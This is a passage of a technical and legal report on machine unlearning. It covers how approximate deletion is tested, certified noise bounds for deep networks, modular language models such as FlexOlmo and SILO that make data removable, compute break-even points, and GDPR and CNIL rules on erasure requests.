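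Scoring at this standard takes far more computation than approximate deletion saves. The most reliable version used 1,024 original and 1,024 retrained networks for each estimate and repeated this 20 times, or about 41,000 training runs. Versions that used less computation gave nearly the same ranking, except the one that used the least, which the competition had used. It started every run from a single original network and underrated Fanchuan. The organisers point out that approximate deletion has no purpose if checking it takes more computation than retraining. Testing a method once and then reusing it would spread the computation over many deletions, but only if the method's performance carries over to new requests.

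### Approximate methods beside SISA

The only exact method in the competition was retraining. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* compares approximate methods with SISA, the sharding method, on networks that do some of a database's work. One network answers count and sum queries approximately, one estimates how many rows a query will return, and one generates synthetic rows. The table shows the results after deleting everyone in one age range, about 10% of a census table with 48,000 rows. Errors are average relative errors, in per cent, on the remaining rows. The synthetic-data score is the quality of a classifier trained on the generated rows, where higher is better. Speed-ups are in running time, relative to one full retraining.

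| Method | Count queries: error | Speed-up | Row estimates: error | Speed-up | Synthetic data: score | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | 16.3 | 1 | 16.9 | 1 | 61.1 | 1 |
| Further training on retained data | 16.9 | 11.5 | 10.2 | 1.8 | 60.1 | 16.3 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 153.3 | 10.4 | 97.6 | 2.4 | failed | – |
| NegGrad+ | 20.2 | 10.9 | 10.4 | 1.9 | 60.4 | 16.3 |
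| SCRUB | 17.4 | 3.6 | 11.7 | 1.6 | not applicable | – |
| SISA | 13.8 | 10.0 | 48.4 | 8.4 | 54.1 | 7.8 |

Further training on the retained data was the best all-round choice. SISA was accurate on count queries but had nearly three times the error of retraining on row estimates, because each shard's model performed poorly on data ranges it had not seen. SISA's speed-ups also benefited from sorting the rows by the column used for deletion, so that deleting 10% of the rows affected only one or two of the five shards. With rows assigned at random, every shard would have needed retraining.

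However, further training left traces of the deleted rows. The query network assigns a likelihood to each row, and the average likelihood of the deleted rows was 0.98 before deletion and 0.04 after retraining. Further training lowered it only to 0.13, NegGrad+ to 0.07 and SCRUB to 0.18. On a table of 11 million vehicle records, further training left the likelihood at about twice its value after retraining.

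These networks had only two to five hidden layers. In image classification, where networks typically have more than 20 layers, other studies found that further training alone deletes data poorly. In the paper's own tests on image networks with three convolutional layers, SCRUB lost most of its advantage over further training, which suggests that depth partly explains the difference.

### Why weak tests flatter a method

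Developers usually test approximate deletion with membership-inference attacks, which try to determine whether a model trained on a given record. Models tend to have a lower loss on records they trained on, so a simple attack trains a classifier to separate the losses on the forget set from those on records the model never saw. If the classifier is right only half the time, the deletion passes the test.

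*Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* includes such a test, with a random 5% of the training rows as the forget set. The attack was right 57.5% of the time on the original model, before any deletion, and 49.3% of the time on a model retrained without the forget set. With uncertainties of three to four points, it barely distinguished the two models. Further training passed the test with 51.3%, and gradient ascent passed with 52.5%, although gradient ascent had reduced the model's test accuracy from 82% to 8%.

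A single classifier is a weak attack because some records are harder than others. A network may give an easy photograph a probability of 0.99 whether or not it trained on it, while a hard one might get 0.95 after training and 0.60 without it. If the network had trained only on the hard photograph, a tester who used a threshold of 0.97 for both would wrongly conclude that it had trained only on the easy one. A stronger attack, LiRA, treats each record separately. The tester trains many models with and without the record, notes the range of probabilities in each case, and checks which range better fits the model being tested. The competition's scoring works in a similar way. Triantafillou and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hayes and colleagues, which found that attacks of this type are much stronger than earlier ones, and that tests using the earlier ones had overestimated the privacy that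 deletion methods provide.

Even a strong attack can show only that deletion failed, not that it worked. The competition's test used one number from one photograph at a time. An attack that combined results from many photographs, or used the networks' weights, might separate the updated networks from the retrained ones more easily, so the true ε could be higher than the estimate.

Accuracy on the forget set is an even simpler check, and the most common one. In the competition, networks retrained without the deleted photographs still labelled 85.6% of them correctly, because a network can guess the age of people it has never seen. Networks that were only trained further labelled 93.6% correctly. But methods with nearly the same accuracy on the forget set had very different forgetting scores, so matching the retrained networks' accuracy is weak evidence that the rest of the distribution matches.

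A method can also delete too much. If the updated model does unusually badly on the deleted records, its errors reveal them just as unusually good performance would. Researchers call this the Streisand effect.

The same objection applies to a measure that Tran and Woo propose. They train the updated model on the forget set again and sum, over the training steps, the gap between its loss and the best achievable loss. Fast relearning suggests that the model retained information about the deleted data, and it can reveal traces that don't show in the model's predictions. But Tran and Woo try to make relearning as slow as possible. Deletion is defined by matching a retrained model, so the updated model should learn the data neither faster nor more slowly than a retrained one would.

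Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, likewise argue for testing how easily deleted knowledge returns when the weights change slightly. They removed one class from a network trained on CIFAR-10 and then made small weight changes designed to bring it back. Every approximate method except further training on the retained data gave results clearly different from a retrained network's. The deleted images had been altered to make them hard to learn from, so this is only indirect evidence about ordinary deletion.

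### Proven bounds for deep networks

Some methods add enough noise to prove a bound instead of relying on tests. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, do this for any loss function, convex or not. Their method first shrinks the weight vector to a maximum length C₀ if it is longer. It then trains on the retained data for T steps, clipping each gradient to a length C₁ and adding normally distributed noise to every weight. The noise needs a standard deviation σ given by

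σ² = 9 ln(1/δ) × (C₀ + C₁γT)² / (ε²T),

where γ is the learning rate. If the learning rate is small enough that C₁γT equals C₀, σ is 6C₀√(ln(1/δ))/(ε√T), so four times as many steps halve the noise in each step. The developer can in this way exchange running time for accuracy. The total noise over all steps does not shrink, but the training between additions can repair some of the damage.

Large networks need a lot of noise. With ε = 1, δ = 0.00001 and 1,000 steps, σ is about 0.64C₀. In a network with a million weights, the noise vector added at each step is therefore about 640 times as long as the longest weight vector the method allows. Koloskova and colleagues use a tighter formula in practice, but the length of the noise vector still grows with the square root of the number of weights.

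Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, applied this method to a small image transformer trained on CIFAR-10. The model's accuracy fell from 88% to below 20%, and another 300 steps of ordinary training did not restore it.

They also explain why a tighter calculation cannot solve the problem alone. The guarantee holds for any starting weights, and the number of steps does not depend on them. Suppose the method takes a trained network and returns a good one 95% of the time, in far fewer steps than retraining needs. It must then produce nearly the same distribution of results from random weights. With ε = 1, it could fail at most about 14% of the time (e × 5%). The method could therefore train a good network from scratch in those few steps, which contradicts the assumption that retraining takes longer. A method with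 this kind of guarantee cannot be both accurate and much faster than retraining.

Dolgova and Stich make two changes. They divide the weights into blocks and add noise to one block at a time. With ten blocks, each step's noise vector is about a third as long, but the method needs ten times as many noisy steps. They also replace C₀ with an estimate of the distance between a network trained on all the data and one trained without the forget set, so the method no longer protects against every possible starting point.

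Deleting one class of CIFAR-10 with their method took 51 seconds, compared with 46 minutes for retraining, and left the network with a test accuracy of 83.4%, compared with 86.1% for a retrained one. But the bound is only as reliable as the estimated distance. To estimate this distance, they trained ten pairs of networks with and without some of the data, which would take about 15 hours at 46 minutes per run. This is worthwhile only if the developer can use the estimate for many requests, and a different pattern of deletions requires a new one. If the estimate later turns out to be too low, the developer can recalculate ε without repeating the deletion.

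The pattern of deletions also affects methods that extend certified removal, the Newton update for linear models, to deep networks. Guo and Cao (2026), in *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift*, point out that deletion requests often cluster, for example when people in one country use a new privacy right. The remaining data then differ in distribution from the original data, the Newton step ends farther from the weights that retraining would produce, and the method has to add more noise. In their test on CIFAR-10, the updated model lost more accuracy relative to retraining as the shift grew. They propose taking several short steps, each limited to a region where the approximation holds.

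### Deleting data and suppressing a topic

With language models, "unlearning" often means something different from deletion. Koloskova and colleagues distinguish removing particular training points from removing a concept, such as everything a model has learned about Harry Potter. If one person withdraws a post about Harry Potter, the correct result is a model trained without that post, which can still answer questions about the books because it was trained on thousands of other pages about them. A developer trying to suppress the topic wants a model that cannot answer such questions, but that model may still contain the text of the post.

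Benchmarks differ in whether they allow comparison with a retrained model. TOFU uses 200 fictional authors with 20 questions each. No pretraining data mention them, so a model that never trained on their profiles is a valid reference. WMDP measures dangerous knowledge. RWKU tests whether developers can remove what a model knows about 200 famous people without being given any training text. For both, nobody can say which training points to delete, so there is no retrained model to match.

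In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well facts could be suppressed in three language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They defined forget quality as the relative drop in a model's accuracy on the unwanted facts, so a fall from 80% to 20% scores 75%. They also used a general test to measure how much of its reasoning ability each model kept.

PALU makes a model uncertain about the first words of an answer. On the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, it achieved a forget quality of 93.0% but kept only 49.9% of the model's reasoning ability. RMU, which scrambles the model's internal representation of unwanted material, kept 99.2% of reasoning ability but left most of the facts in place, with a forget quality of 22% on direct questions. None of the six methods did well on forgetting, reasoning and resistance to recovery at once.

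The figure for PALU may be unreliable. In the paper's detailed results for the same model, its forget quality is 21% on direct questions and at most 81% on any type of indirect question, and the paper does not explain the difference. The evidence that PALU damages reasoning is clearer than the evidence that it makes the model forget.

Indirect questions exposed facts that direct ones did not. A model may fail to give a person's nationality but still name the continent of that person's country. One method, which subtracts a learned direction from the weights, had a forget quality on Llama of 64% for questions that chain two facts and 28% for questions that reason backwards from a false consequence. In some cases accuracy on indirect questions rose after the supposed deletion. Qian and colleagues then tried to bring the facts back without giving the model new information, and every method yielded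 some of them on every model.

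## Language models built from removable parts

Methods that suppress facts in a finished language model often damage it or leave the facts recoverable. A developer who expects deletion requests can instead decide before training which data may have to be deleted, and keep them in a part of the system that is easy to remove. That part can be a module, an adapter, a searchable collection of text or a few examples in the prompt. Deletion then takes little computation, but most of these designs need more computation for every answer.

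### Why retraining is out of proportion

The base model of FlexOlmo, the main example in this section, has 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Its developers trained it on 1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Training took three days on 512 H100 graphics processors, or about 37,000 processor-hours. Someone who withdraws 50 posts of 200 tokens each removes a hundred-millionth of that text.

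If the developer collects 1,000 such requests and retrains once, the computation falls to 37 processor-hours per person, but everyone has to wait. SISA would shorten each retraining, but with 20 shards each model would train on only 50 billion tokens.

### How FlexOlmo works

In July 2025, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, and several universities released FlexOlmo (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025). They designed it for organisations, such as hospitals, that want to contribute to a shared model without handing over their data and may later want to withdraw.

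A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Every layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts model has several feed-forward networks per layer, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Developers normally train all the experts and the router together, so every part depends on all the data. FlexOlmo separates the training:

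1. The developer trains an ordinary model on public data, publishes it and never changes it again.
2. Each data owner adds one new expert per layer, which starts as a copy of the public one. The owner trains only these copies and their router entries, on 50 billion tokens of its own data. The public expert stays active beside them.
3. The owner sends back the trained module but not the data.
4. The developer places all the modules side by side and stacks their router entries into one table.

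A router entry is a list of numbers that the router multiplies with a token's internal representation to get a score. The entry starts as the average representation of 1,000 of the owner's documents, so tokens that resemble those documents score high. During training, each owner compares its module only with the public one, not with other owners' modules. FlexOlmo therefore lowers every owner's score by a fixed amount, so that a module is selected only where it is clearly useful.

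Suppose the router picks two experts per token and gives one token scores of 2.0 for the mathematics module, 1.0 for the public expert and 0.5 for the news module. The router turns the two highest scores into weights of e²/(e² + e¹) = 0.73 and 0.27, and the layer's output is the weighted sum of those two experts' outputs. If the owner of the mathematics data withdraws, the developer erases that module and its router entries and can leave every other parameter unchanged. The router then sends the same token to the public expert with weight 0.62 and to the news module with weight 0.38.

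### Is the removal exact?

Removing an owner's module exactly deletes that owner's whole dataset. The public model and the other modules never depended on the withdrawn data, so the remaining system has the same distribution as one assembled without that owner.

The version with the best scores does not quite meet this standard. After assembling it, the developer tunes all the router entries together on public documents that resemble each owner's data. A classifier trained on samples of that data selects the documents, so every router entry depends slightly on every dataset. To delete one owner's data exactly, the developer would have to repeat the tuning without the documents selected for that owner. This takes 5 billion tokens, a tenth of the training for one module. The developer can instead skip the tuning, which lowers the average score by about one point.

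### What separate training costs in quality

Shi and colleagues first tested FlexOlmo with four datasets: public web text, mathematics, educational text and code. The average in the table covers eight groups of tests, each scored from 0 to 100. The other three columns each show one group.

| Model | Average | General knowledge (MMLU) | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 | 57.0 | 8.1 | 1.0 |
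| Separate models with averaged predictions | 43.4 | 59.6 | 21.2 | 22.3 |
| FlexOlmo without router tuning | 46.7 | 58.1 | 51.5 | 18.2 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 | 59.9 | 50.7 | 17.3 |
| Joint training, equal compute, half the data | 46.3 | 57.8 | 49.4 | 22.2 |
| Joint training, twice the compute, all the data | 51.5 | 63.1 | 53.4 | 27.0 |

A mixture trained jointly on all the data scored 3.7 points higher than FlexOlmo, but it took about twice as much computation to train. A joint model with the same compute as FlexOlmo was trained on only half the data and scored 1.5 points lower. FlexOlmo's lead there is weak evidence, because the test used only 100 questions per subtask. Both joint models were clearly better than FlexOlmo at code.

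The abstract reports an average relative improvement of 41% over the public model, but the average score rose only 30%, from 36.9 to 47.8. Relative gains are very large when the starting score is close to zero, as with code, which rose from 1.0 to 17.3. Mathematics and code account for two thirds of the absolute gain in the average, and general knowledge rose by less than 3 points.

When the owners trained their modules without the public expert alongside, the modules diverged and the assembled model scored only 38.8. Averaging the predictions of separate models, which resembles how SISA combines shards, also did worse than the router. The router can choose different experts for each token and in each layer, so a strong module's output doesn't have to be averaged with the output of weak ones.

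The full version has eight datasets, including news, creative writing, academic papers and Reddit posts. It scored 52.4 on a wider set of tests, compared with 42.4 for the public model. Shi and colleagues then removed the news module without any retraining. The model became worse at writing news articles and changed little on unrelated tasks. A large loss on news was unlikely, since the public model alone scored 76.0 on that test and the full model 80.7.

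### Larger models and slower answers

FlexOlmo's scores improved with the number of active experts up to four and then levelled off. With four of eight experts active, each token passes through about 20 billion of the model's 37 billion parameters, compared with 7 billion for the public model alone.

Shi and colleagues also applied the design to a stronger public model, which they had trained on more than 4 trillion tokens. They added modules for mathematics and code and kept all three experts active. The combined model scored 52.8, compared with 49.8 for an ordinary model trained from the same starting point with the same budget. It needed 2.5 times as much computation per prediction, rather than three times, because the attention part runs only once however many experts are active.

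Exactly deleting one of these datasets therefore takes almost no computation, but the organisation has used extra computation on every answer since launch to make this possible. Part of that computation also produces the three-point gain in quality, so deletion doesn't account for all of it.

### A module covers a dataset, not a person

If one person withdraws from the Reddit dataset, removing the module would also discard everyone else's posts, and the result would differ from a model retrained on the remaining posts. The owner can instead retrain the module without that person's posts. Retraining on 50 billion tokens would take roughly 1,800 processor-hours at the base model's rate. That is a twentieth of the work of training the base model, but still far too much for a handful of posts. An owner could also split its module's training into slices, although Shi and colleagues do not test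 this.

The owner also has to find the person's data. For the Reddit set, the developers chose 151 forums and had another language model rewrite the posts there as exam questions, so a person's words remain mainly in those questions. Deleting the original post doesn't remove the questions made from it, so the owner needs a record linking the two.

Removing a module cannot delete data from the public part, which is trained on general web pages that may well mention private individuals. Deleting that data would require retraining the public part, which would invalidate all the other modules because their owners trained them against the frozen original. With seven modules, a single such deletion would mean training on 1.35 trillion tokens.

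Removing a module also does not delete copies that other people have downloaded, and anyone can download the modules of an open model like this one. To measure how much training text a module can expose, Shi and colleagues prompted models with the first 32 tokens of 10,000 documents from the mathematics data and counted the documents that each model reproduced nearly word for word in any of ten attempts. A model trained further on the mathematics data reproduced 1.6% of them, FlexOlmo with its mathematics module 0.7%, and the public model 0.1%. The public model was not trained on these documents, so its 0.1% probably reflects predictable text. Shi and colleagues advise owners of sensitive data to train their modules with differential privacy.

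### Later modular models

Smaller modules would make it practical to keep more of them, each covering fewer people. *FlexMoRE* (Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) shrinks FlexOlmo's modules after training. It subtracts the public expert's weights from each module's weights and keeps only the strongest patterns in the difference. The number of patterns kept is the rank, and a lower rank needs fewer parameters. The compressed model scored 47.18 with 10.75 billion parameters, while FlexOlmo scored 45.46 with 33.27 billion.

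The improvement in score is less certain than the saving in memory, because Pirchert and colleagues chose each module's rank by its score on one of the six test groups that make up the average. With one rank for all modules, the compressed model scored 45.60, about the same as FlexOlmo. The news module did best at rank 1, which cut it to 0.04% of its original size. This suggests that the full news module contributed almost nothing to these tests, none of which measure news writing. Retraining a module after a person withdraws would take no less computation, because the method trains the full module before compressing it. Training small modules directly might solve this, but Pirchert and colleagues leave that for later work.

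FlexOlmo's modules are for pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from raw text. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and solve problems. Their system, BAR, has modules for mathematics, code, tool use and safety. It scored 49.1, compared with 50.5 for retraining on all the domains together.

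BAR is much less suited to deletion than FlexOlmo. Freezing all the shared layers did not work. A tool-use module trained that way scored 20.3 on its own task, compared with 46.4 when the layers that read and produce tokens could also change. In the final stage of training, reinforcement learning, every shared parameter can change. BAR then averages the versions of the shared layers, so these layers still reflect the mathematics data after the developer removes the mathematics module. A developer who kept all the versions could recompute the average without one of them and retrain the router.

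A second problem, harder to repair, is that every module is trained on the same general instructions, so a person whose text is among them has influenced every module. Without these instructions, the mathematics module's overall score fell from 36.8 to 25.8. Morrison and colleagues designed BAR to reduce the computation needed for updates and do not present it as a deletion method.

*EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) trains all the experts together but restricts the tokens of each document to a shared pool of experts. Groups of experts then specialise by themselves, and keeping only a quarter of the experts lowers the score by just one point. This saves memory, but joint training shapes the whole model, so dropping a group of experts does not guarantee that any particular document's influence is gone.

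### Adapters trained on slices

Many organisations take a pretrained model and train it further on their own, smaller dataset. They commonly use low-rank adapters, which keep the original weights fixed and add the product of two thin matrices to them. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 16 has about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix.

Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, use adapters to avoid most of the retraining that SISA needs. Their system, S3T, splits the data into shards and slices as SISA does, but it gives each slice its own layers. It trains the adapter in the model's last layer on slice 1, then freezes it and trains the adapter one layer down on slices 1 and 2, and so on. The adapters for slices 1 and 2 are therefore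 trained without any data from slice 3. If someone whose data is in slice 3 withdraws it, the developer switches off the adapters from slice 3 onwards and keeps using the same model, so there is no need to store a copy of the model for every slice.

A deletion in slice 1 would still disable all the adapters. S3T therefore trains several copies of each shard's adapters before launch, each with the slices in a different order. With four slices, the orders are 1-2-3-4, 4-1-2-3, 3-4-1-2 and 2-3-4-1. After a deletion in slice 1, the best remaining copy is 2-3-4-1, which keeps its adapters for slices 2, 3 and 4. After another deletion in slice 2, the best is 3-4-1-2, which keeps those for slices 3 and 4.

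Suppose two random people in the same shard withdraw and the developer postpones all retraining. With a single slice order, the model keeps at least half of the shard's slices only if both people are in slices 3 or 4, which has a probability of 25%. With four rotated orders, it keeps at least half unless the two people are in opposite slices (1 and 3, or 2 and 4), so the probability is 75%.

Eventually no usable adapters remain and the developer has to start again. With five shards of four slices and one order, this happens once deletions have reached the first slice of every shard, after about 46 random requests on average. With four orders, every slice comes first in one of the copies, so deletions must reach all 20 slices, which takes about 72 requests on average. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues prove that training more copies than there are slices in a shard does not postpone this point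 further. In an experiment with 32 slices and eight copies, S3T handled 1.6 times as many requests as SISA before it had to start again.

The S3T paper calls the method exact because no active parameter depends on a deleted record. It doesn't meet the definition in the first section, because S3T also stops using other people's data in the affected slices, which retraining would keep. The model gets worse with each request, and the number of adapters switched off reveals that deletions have occurred. However, each deletion takes effect at once, without taking the system offline. For 1,000 requests on a set of small photographs, SISA took 2.8 times as long as S3T in total, and retraining after every request took 25 times as long.

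Training in slices did little harm to language models. On eight tests, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters averaged 60.8 after training in slices, 61.1 after ordinary fine-tuning and 58.7 with no fine-tuning. With 13 billion parameters, the averages were 63.5, 63.4 and 61.4. Fine-tuning added only two or three points, so these tests could reveal only a small loss from slicing. They also measure how slicing affects accuracy, but not how splitting the data into shards does. With five shards, every answer needs five passes through the model, and training four copies takes four times the computation before launch. As with all adapter methods, the deletion guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data.

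### Text in a searchable store

A developer can also keep text out of the weights. In *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) train a 1.3-billion-parameter model only on public-domain or permissively licensed text. They put books, news and emails that someone might want removed in a separate store, which the system searches whenever it makes a prediction. This is a language-model version of nearest-neighbour prediction, the lazy method from the first section.

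For every token in the store, the system saves a list of 2,048 numbers that represents the text before it. To predict the next word, it represents the current text in the same way, finds the most similar stored passages and looks up the words that followed them. It then mixes the probabilities based on those words with the model's own. If the model gives a name a probability of 0.01 and the similar passages give it 0.6, an equal mix gives 0.305.

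Min and colleagues measured quality by perplexity. A perplexity of 12 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely ones, so lower is better. Average perplexity across eight kinds of text was 19.0 for the model alone and 12.0 with the store. Pythia, a model of similar size trained mostly on restricted text, scored 11.3. The store helped most with news, lowering perplexity from 23.3 to 8.0, and least with books, lowering it from 19.3 to 17.4. The comparison favours SILO somewhat, because each kind of text had its own store filled with similar documents. Adding a store also improves Pythia.

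To test deletion, Min and colleagues measured how well the system predicted each of the seven Harry Potter books with the other six in the store. Perplexity averaged 12.9. When they removed all the Harry Potter books, average perplexity rose to 16.5, close to the 17.4 the model scored without a store. Other books in the store probably explain the remaining difference.

Removing a passage is an ordinary database operation and works for a single sentence as well as for a book. The deletion may not be exact, however, because fast search programs usually group the stored entries around centroids calculated from the data. A strict deletion has to update those centroids too, which is the clustering problem from the second section. Copies and quotations in other documents also remain until someone finds and deletes them.

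The trained part of the model is fixed, like FlexOlmo's public part. Min and colleagues chose its data by copyright status and did not filter out personal information. More than a quarter of the text in the version they tested most is legal material such as court decisions, which can name the people involved. Protecting authors' rights in this way may not help a person who wants their name removed from an old judgment.

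The store is also large and slow to search. At four bytes per number, one billion tokens take about 8 terabytes before compression, and a trillion would take 8 petabytes. Min and colleagues found that larger stores and more accurate searches improve predictions but slow them down. Their system was considerably slower than the model alone. A simpler version stores only text and puts the most similar passage before the user's input. It was faster and needed less memory, but it predicted text less accurately, with a perplexity of 16.9 instead of 12.0.

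### Examples in the prompt

For a narrow task, an organisation may not need to train a model. It can put a few solved examples in the prompt for the model to imitate, which is called in-context learning. It can then delete an example by replacing it in the prompt.

The choice of examples can depend on deleted data. If the developer picks examples at random, replacing a deleted one with another random pick is enough. But some tasks work better with varied examples, which a common method finds by clustering the whole dataset and taking the example nearest to each cluster's centre. Muresanu, Thudi and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearnable Algorithms for In-context Learning*, cluster with quantized k-means so that most deletions leave the clusters unchanged. Their method, ERASE, did about as well as ordinary clustering, but the gap in the proof of exactness described in the second section applies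 to it too. With datasets of a few hundred examples, a developer could simply recluster after every request.

Muresanu and colleagues compared in-context learning with fine-tuning a LLaMA model on 15 difficult tasks. With three or four examples in the prompt, in-context learning matched fine-tuning on several tasks but fell behind on others, and the researchers could not predict which. Deleting an example took almost no computation, but answering each question took more because the model had to reread the examples.

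They therefore measure how many questions an organisation can answer per deletion request before the cheaper deletion stops paying for itself:

break-even = (computation to retrain − computation to delete) / extra computation per question

On a task about understanding sports, retraining the fine-tuned model took 71 trillion operations per deletion request. Answering a question took 7.0 billion operations with the fine-tuned model and 20.7 billion with two examples in the prompt, a difference of 13.7 billion. The two methods therefore use equal compute at about 5,200 questions per deletion request (71 trillion / 13.7 billion). With four examples, this break-even point falls to about 2,600. Fine-tuning four separate models on a quarter of the data each, as in SISA, puts it at about 2,700, because every question then needs all four models.

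Long questions lower the break-even point. On a task with long dialogues, the same calculation with two examples gives about 440 questions (Muresanu and colleagues' table gives 40, which does not match their cost figures). Batching deletion requests also lowers it, as they acknowledge, because one fine-tuning run can handle many requests. If 100 deletion requests arrive together on the sports task, the break-even point falls to about 52 questions per request. In-context learning is therefore cheapest for small systems that receive many deletion requests relative to their use.

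### The break-even point for a large model

FlexOlmo would have to predict about 8.3 trillion tokens, or 8.3 billion answers of 1,000 tokens, before its extra computation equaled that of retraining the ordinary model once. In the scaled-up comparison, retraining would mean processing about 4.15 trillion tokens. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as predicting one, so retraining would take as much computation as about 12.5 trillion predictions. FlexOlmo's extra computation per token is 1.5 times that of an ordinary prediction.

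A service that gives a billion answers a day would reach this point in about eight days. Unless datasets are removed more often than that, retraining a single model would take less computation. A hospital group that gives 10,000 answers a day would need more than 2,000 years to reach it, so the modular model would take far less computation even if only one dataset is ever removed.

The calculation attributes all of the extra computation to deletion, although some of it improves the answers. It also depends on one developer being able to gather all the data and retrain on them. Owners who are not allowed to share their records cannot contribute to that retraining, so a module trained on their own premises may be their only option.

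## How organisations answer real deletion requests

The best design depends on how often people ask for deletion and how long the organisation may take to comply. Data protection law sets the deadline and determines which requests an organisation must grant, but it is much less clear on whether a model trained on the data has to change.

### What the GDPR requires, and by when

Article 17 of the GDPR, *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)*, gives people a right to have their data erased "without undue delay", but only on certain grounds. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the EU's data protection regulators, lists six of them in *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026):

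- The organisation no longer needs the data.
- The person withdraws consent, and the organisation has no other legal basis for using the data.
- The person successfully objects to the use.
- The organisation used the data unlawfully.
- Another law requires erasure.
- An online service collected the data from a child on the basis of consent.

An organisation may still refuse if it needs the data for freedom of expression, a legal duty, a public task, public health or legal claims. It may also refuse if erasure would seriously impair archiving in the public interest, research or statistics.

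The French regulator CNIL explains in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) that an organisation must respond to a request as soon as possible and within one month at the latest. It can take two more months if requests are complex or numerous, provided it tells the person. CNIL gives the extent of the retraining as one possible reason for the extension, and accepts that one periodic retraining can serve several requests.

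A request that arrives just after a retraining has started must wait for the next one to finish. The time from one start to the next, plus the time a retraining takes, must therefore fit within the limit. If retraining takes a week, a one-month limit allows about three weeks between starts, and a three-month limit allows about twelve.

Erasing a record from training data is like erasing it from any other large dataset, except that the organisation first has to find it. Organisations often struggle with this, and the EDPB found that many exclude back-ups from deletion by default without giving a reason. Regulators have yet to settle what "without undue delay" means for back-ups. This matters for methods such as SISA, where deletion is exact only once the developer has also erased the old saved parameters.

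CNIL also accepts that an organisation need not keep identifying details in its training data just to answer later requests. If it cannot tell whose data it holds, it need not keep the training data for that purpose either. But retraining, SISA and DaRE forests all need the remaining data and a record of which points belong to whom. An organisation that keeps as little personal data as possible may therefore be unable to delete exactly. People can help it find their data by supplying a username, a photograph or the address of a web page, but only if it still has data to search.

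### When a trained model has to change

The main EU guidance on models is the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024* (2024). The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, so nobody can demand erasure from an anonymous model. The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training set from the model, or obtain it through queries, even by accident, taking into account all the means someone might reasonably use. Regulators have to judge this case by case. A model that imitates a particular person's voice, for example, cannot be anonymous.

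A model passes this legal test if nobody can get personal data out of it, whereas exact deletion, as defined in the first section, requires the model to have the same distribution as one retrained without the data. A model can meet either standard without meeting the other. Suppose a company groups a million customers into ten clusters and keeps only the ten centroids. Each centroid averages about 100,000 people, so the model is probably anonymous, and the company could leave it unchanged after a withdrawal, although exact deletion would still require an update. Conversely, a language model retrained without a person's own posts meets the definition of exact deletion, but it may still repeat what newspapers wrote about them.

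If a model is not anonymous, CNIL holds that people's rights apply to it, but it weighs the risk to the person against the cost to the organisation. It gives two examples:

- A public figure asks the developer of a large language model to erase them. The model gives its users correct information about the positions that certain public figures hold, and retraining it would be very expensive. The developer may in principle refuse.
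- An insurance model reveals the financial settlement of a customer's claim when someone asks certain questions. The insurer must in principle offer a solution.

CNIL also notes that some models explicitly contain training data. Support vector machines store some of their training points, and some systems search a collection of documents before they answer. Deletion is technically possible in these cases, so an organisation can hardly argue that it cannot find the data.

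Because this balance takes cost into account, the duty to delete grows as deletion gets cheaper. CNIL warns organisations that they may later have to grant requests they can refuse now. An organisation that has prepared for deletion therefore has a weaker case for refusing than one that trained a single large model. On its own, this would reward organisations for not preparing. The GDPR's requirement of data protection by design counters that incentive, but neither regulator explains whether it obliges developers to choose an architecture that makes deletion cheap.

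They also don't define how close an updated model must be to a retrained one. The EDPB mentions unlearning only as one of several optional safeguards. For example, a developer could let people report that a model repeats their data. The developer could then reproduce the problem and try suitable unlearning techniques. Such safeguards can help a developer who relies on "legitimate interest", a legal basis that doesn't require consent but does require the developer's interest to outweigh the risks to people.

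The GDPR may soon change. On 21 October 2026, the EU member states agreed their negotiating position on amendments, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). A new article would expressly allow organisations to develop and run AI models with personal data on the basis of legitimate interest. Many developers already rely on this basis, but its use has been legally disputed, as the German news site KIberblick reports in *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). The amendments are not yet law, and Parliament expects to adopt its own position in February 2027.

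The change would affect deletion because people could not withdraw consent if the organisation had never asked for it. They would instead have to object for reasons relating to their own situation, and the organisation could refuse if it had compelling grounds. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states want to keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data. The question of whether a model is anonymous would therefore remain.

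Since 2025, California's privacy law has expressly recognised that personal information can exist in AI systems that are capable of outputting it. The right to deletion therefore covers many models, but the law does not specify how to delete information from one. The state's Delete Act, passed in 2023, covers data brokers, which sell information about people they have no direct relationship with. A resident can send one request to all registered brokers through a state website. From August 2026, brokers must collect these requests at least every 45 days, which groups the requests into batches.

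### Orders to erase a whole model

Regulators can also act without a request from the people concerned. If a developer trained a model on personal data unlawfully, EU regulators can order it to erase the unlawfully used part of the dataset or, if that is not possible, the whole dataset, the model or both. The EDPB requires such an order to be proportionate, and regulators may consider whether retraining would solve the problem. A developer who can retrain quickly without the unlawful data therefore has a better chance of keeping a working system.

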